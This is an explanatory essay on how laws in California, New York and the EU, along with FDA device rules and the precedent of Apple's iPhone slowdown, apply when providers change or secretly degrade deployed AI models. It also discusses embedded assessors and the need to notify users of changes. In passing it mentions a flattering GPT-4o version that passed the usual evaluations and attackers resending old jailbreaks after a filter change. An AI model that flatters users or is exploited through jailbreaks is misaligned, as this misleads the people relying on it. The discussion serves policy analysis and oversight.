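California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and now in effect, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model of this kind or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar details. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The law doesn't require the report to list what has changed since the previous version.

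The law also doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to report. A company could count any further training, or only training that raises a dangerous capability past some threshold. It must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so it can't change its criteria secretly. It can also be penalised for failing to follow its framework. Anthropic argued that developers should update a model's system card if they substantially modify the model. Readers still have to check each company's framework to find out what it has promised.

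Only California's Attorney General can enforce the penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. A change that saved a provider $1 million a week would cover the maximum penalty for one violation within a week. The law therefore relies heavily on companies wanting to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model above the same computing threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's Attorney General will enforce it, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act*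 (2026) describes a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the other two laws with one Illinois has enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California may go further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory outside oversight on November 18. Outside overseers could make it harder for a company to define "substantially modified" to suit itself, but the proposal is not yet law. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. That case concerns cybersecurity incidents, so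 it may not settle when a company must disclose a change to a deployed model.

### Changing a service during a contract

The consumer rule in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) is closer to what an ordinary subscriber needs. National laws have applied it since January 1, 2022. Article 19 covers changes to digital services supplied over a period of time, whether the trader alters the weights, the system prompt or something else.

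A trader may always make changes needed to keep the service in line with the contract, such as repairing a fault. It may make any other change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader clearly tells the consumer about it.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. In that case, the trader must explain the change and the right to leave reasonably far in advance on a "durable medium", meaning something the consumer can keep, such as an email. A dialog box that disappears after one click probably would not qualify. The right to leave doesn't apply if the consumer can keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

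Article 19 gives an annual subscriber much more than a monthly one. Someone who paid €240 for a year and left after three months because of a harmful change would normally get €180 back. Someone paying €20 a month could have cancelled anyway and would recover at most part of one payment. Few people would go to court over €20, but national authorities can also act on consumers' behalf.

The directive also judges harm by what is normal for that type of service. A subscriber whose carefully refined prompts stop working might have trouble showing more than minor harm if most people's prompts still work. The directive protects only consumers, so the law firm and the hospital can't rely on Article 19. Neither can the firm's clerk, because she is using the model for her employer's business.

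### Four changes under the rules

Suppose a large developer makes four changes to a leading model that it also hosts. It lowers the default reasoning effort, rewrites the system prompt, secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model, and retires an old model while redirecting its users to a new one. The cheaper model and the new one are already on the market, each with its own safety report. The table shows the most likely reading of each rule, though no court has yet ruled on how they apply to changes like these.

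| Change | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 and, from 2027, RAISE | Article 19, for EU consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | Update and reassessment only if the case for acceptable risk is materially weaker | Report only if the change counts as a substantial modification | Notice, plus a right to leave if the harm is more than minor |
| New system prompt | Same test as for lower effort | Same test as for lower effort | Notice if the prompt changes the service, plus a right to leave if the harm is more than minor |
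| Cheaper substitute | Probably nothing new to report | Probably nothing new to report | Notice and possibly a right to leave, and secrecy may also break the contract |
| Retirement with redirection | No specific duty to warn users | No specific duty to warn users | Advance notice and a right to leave if the harm is more than minor and the old model is no longer available |

The two cost-saving changes that worry customers most, reducing how much a model thinks and substituting a cheaper model, are among the least likely to trigger a safety report, because a weaker model generally poses less risk of catastrophe. A provider that names one model and supplies another is still making a false statement about what it sells, which consumer-protection law prohibits in the EU and the United States. A business customer can also sue for breach of contract. But both remedies require proof, which customers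 may struggle to provide if they see only the model's text.

When a provider retires a model, European consumers may have a legal right to notice, but businesses that use the API depend on the notice periods that providers set for themselves. When OpenAI gave 15 days' warning that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, a European subscriber could have argued that this was not reasonable notice. A company whose software sent millions of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to rely on its contract with Google.

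### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to request approval of specified future changes along with the device itself, so the FDA doesn't have to review each of those updates to an AI product separately.

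The FDA's 2024 guidance divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts. The manufacturer of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, for example, would first describe the changes it wants to make, such as retraining the program for a new brand of scanner. It would then write a protocol specifying the data, the training method, the tests an update must pass and how users will learn about the update. Finally, it would assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

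If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can use it to release retrained versions, but only those that pass the agreed tests. A change that is not in the plan, such as using the program to look for tumours, generally needs a new application.

A hospital could put a similar plan in its contract with a model provider. The contract might allow the provider to move to 8-bit weights or update its safety filters, but not to shorten the model's reasoning. Before each change, the provider would have the new configuration summarize the same 1,000 medical notes. If the approved version makes serious errors in 20 of the summaries, the contract might allow the new configuration up to 25.

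The effect of that limit depends on which version each update is compared with. If each update may add 5 errors to the previous version's total, the model could make 45 errors after five updates without failing a test. Comparing every update with the version the hospital first approved would limit the total to 25. US device law guards against a similar buildup. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that has a change control plan, it must use the older device's version from before the planned changes.

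The Code of Practice includes a much weaker form of advance planning. Signatories give the AI Office a high-level description of how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how its capabilities and tendencies may change, but they don't agree to a pass mark that each update must meet.

The FDA's method works best when a product has a stated purpose. A fixed set of tests suits a stroke detector better than a chatbot that people use for leases, homework and emotional support. A change control plan can also miss a fault that nobody has thought to test for. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's usual evaluations, so it could have passed the tests in a plan built around them. These plans are therefore more promising for particular uses, such as summarising medical notes, than for a whole general-purpose model.

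### Apple's slower phones

No regulator has yet penalised an AI company for secretly degrading a deployed model. The closest precedent is an iPhone update that Apple released in January 2017. As a phone's battery ages, it becomes less able to supply sudden bursts of power, and the phone may switch off without warning. The update prevented some of these shutdowns by slowing the processor in phones with worn batteries. Apple told users that the update reduced shutdowns but not that it could slow their phones.

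In December 2017, John Poole, who ran the company behind the speed test Geekbench, found evidence that Apple's software was slowing some iPhones. He compared large numbers of results from the same iPhone models under different versions of the software. On older versions, most phones of a given model scored about the same, but on newer versions, clusters of phones appeared at lower speeds. Two days later, Apple confirmed that it was slowing phones with ageing batteries. It later apologised for how it had communicated the change.

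In France, a group that campaigns against planned obsolescence filed a complaint against Apple. Planned obsolescence had been a crime there since 2015, but the authorities did not penalise Apple for it. In February 2020, the consumer-protection agency DGCCRF announced that Apple had agreed to pay €25 million for a misleading commercial practice by omission, because it had not told owners that the updates could slow their phones. The agency also noted that many owners could not return to the earlier software and had to replace the battery or even the phone. Apple had to publish a statement about the case on its French website for a month. Because Apple settled, no court ruled on whether the slowdown itself was lawful.

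Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, went further in October 2018 and fined Apple €10 million. Half was for pressing owners to install updates that seriously reduced their phones' performance, without giving them adequate information or an effective way to restore it, which hastened the replacement of the phones. The other half was for failing to tell customers enough about how batteries wear out and how to maintain or replace them. The AGCM also fined Samsung €5 million over software updates that harmed one of its older phones.

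Apple paid €35 million across the two countries, €30 million of it for withholding information. The other €5 million was only partly for withholding information, since the Italian authority also objected to the pressure to update and the lack of a way to reverse the update. A provider could therefore be penalised in Italy for a disclosed change if it forced the change on customers who had no practical alternative.

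The fines were small for a company of Apple's size. Apple had sales of about $260 billion in its 2019 financial year, or roughly the whole French penalty every hour. In 2020 it agreed to much larger settlements, of up to $500 million in a class action and $113 million with a group of American states. It also cut the price of replacement batteries and added a setting that let owners switch off the slowdown.

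The comparison with AI is imperfect because Apple's customers owned the phones it slowed, while AI subscribers rent access, but a rule against misleading customers doesn't depend on ownership. A sound technical reason for a change may not excuse a company from disclosing it. Slowing phones to stop them from shutting down was defensible, just as a provider may reasonably shorten a model's thinking to give faster answers, but the French authorities penalised Apple for not telling owners.

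### Assessors inside the company

Poole could compare phones because their owners ran the same test on them. Testing a hosted model from outside is harder because the provider controls the machines and can change them during the test. An assessor inside the company could look at the records instead.

Anthropic announced such an arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In October, it gave six METR staff members access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

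OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These powers can matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. Delays would be a particular problem for reports on model changes. If a provider cut reasoning effort in March and an assessor who found the change could not publish until June, customers would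 have relied on the weaker model for three months.

An assessor could avoid some of these conflicts by publishing counts instead of technical details. For example, it might report that a provider made 200 changes in a quarter and announced 120 of them, and that 6 of the unannounced changes measurably lowered quality. Those numbers would not help a rival build a better model or an attacker evade a filter.

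The assessor wouldn't need to examine every change either. Suppose 20 of the 200 changes were harmful and undisclosed. An assessor who investigated 20 changes chosen at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. The provider must not be able to choose the sample or leave changes out of the list, so the assessor needs direct access to the systems that record changes.

No law requires either company to continue these arrangements. Assessors also depend on the company for access, which may make them reluctant to publish harsh findings. An assessor appointed by a regulator would have more security, and Newsom's proposal for mandatory third-party oversight could move California in that direction.

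### Control of the model as a security risk

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made a provider's power over its models a national-security question. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On this view, an army that depends on a model has to consider what the supplier could do to that model in a crisis.

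In August, a federal court in California had ruled on a parallel designation, made under another law, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The two decisions reached very different results but do not directly contradict each other, because a supplier can have real power over a product even if the government's reason for punishing it is unlawful. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

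The appeals court's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Any company that hosts a model can alter it, and most suppliers of cloud software can alter their products too. If that ability is enough to make a supplier risky, the government would have reason to distrust nearly all of them. Under a narrower reading, the label would apply only to suppliers that can change a critical product and have shown that they may refuse certain uses. But companies would then be penalised for stating their limits openly, and a supplier that kept quiet about its limits could be more dangerous to depend on.

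The ruling gives providers more reason to give up some control. A government customer might accept a model that runs on its own machines, where the provider can't change the weights without permission. It might also accept a cryptographic commitment that reveals changes, although that would not stop the provider from cutting off access. With such measures, however, the provider could no longer fix a dangerous fault as soon as it found one.

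### The costs of strict notice

A law requiring providers to announce every change in advance would sometimes harm users by delaying fixes. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing its release. If the law had required 30 days' notice, people would have used that version for another month.

Delay can do more harm when an update fixes a safety fault. Suppose users sent GPT-5.5 Instant 1,000 of the hardest prompts about the sexualisation of minors each day, and no other filter caught the answers. At the failure rates OpenAI measured, delaying the May 2026 update by 30 days would have produced 4,860 extra failures. Any notice rule therefore needs an exception for urgent repairs, with an explanation afterwards. Article 19 partly provides one by exempting changes needed to keep a service in line with its contract.

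If a provider made ten changes a week and announced each one, every customer would get 520 notices a year, and most would stop reading them. The provider might combine changes into a few large releases to send fewer notices, but that would make it harder to work out which change broke a customer's system. Most customers would do better with a searchable log and emails only for changes to the weights, precision, default reasoning effort or underlying model.

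Notice can also make safeguards easier to probe. If a provider announces that it has changed its filter for chemistry questions, attackers know when to try their old jailbreaks again. Silence gains the provider little against someone who resends 50 old jailbreaks every morning and will find the change within a day anyway, but a less persistent attacker may never notice it. A public log reveals less to attackers than the warnings on individual requests that Anthropic initially tried to avoid with Claude Fable 5.

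SB 53 offers a possible compromise. Developers can redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A provider could disclose changes to its safeguards in the same way. It would announce that it had changed a filter and that the model might now refuse more chemistry questions, withhold the details that would help an attacker, and give the complete record to a regulator. A chemist whose ordinary request was refused would then have some idea why.

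The choice of trigger affects how carefully providers test. The Code of Practice requires an update once a company has grounds to believe that its safety case is weaker. If a rule applies only to harm the company knows about, a company that tests less will have less to report. The Code limits this problem by also requiring regular evaluations and monitoring. A rule for ordinary quality could avoid the problem by applying to any change, whatever its effect. An engineer who updates a software library may not know that dates in Turkish documents will come out a day early, but the provider can always record that the library changed.
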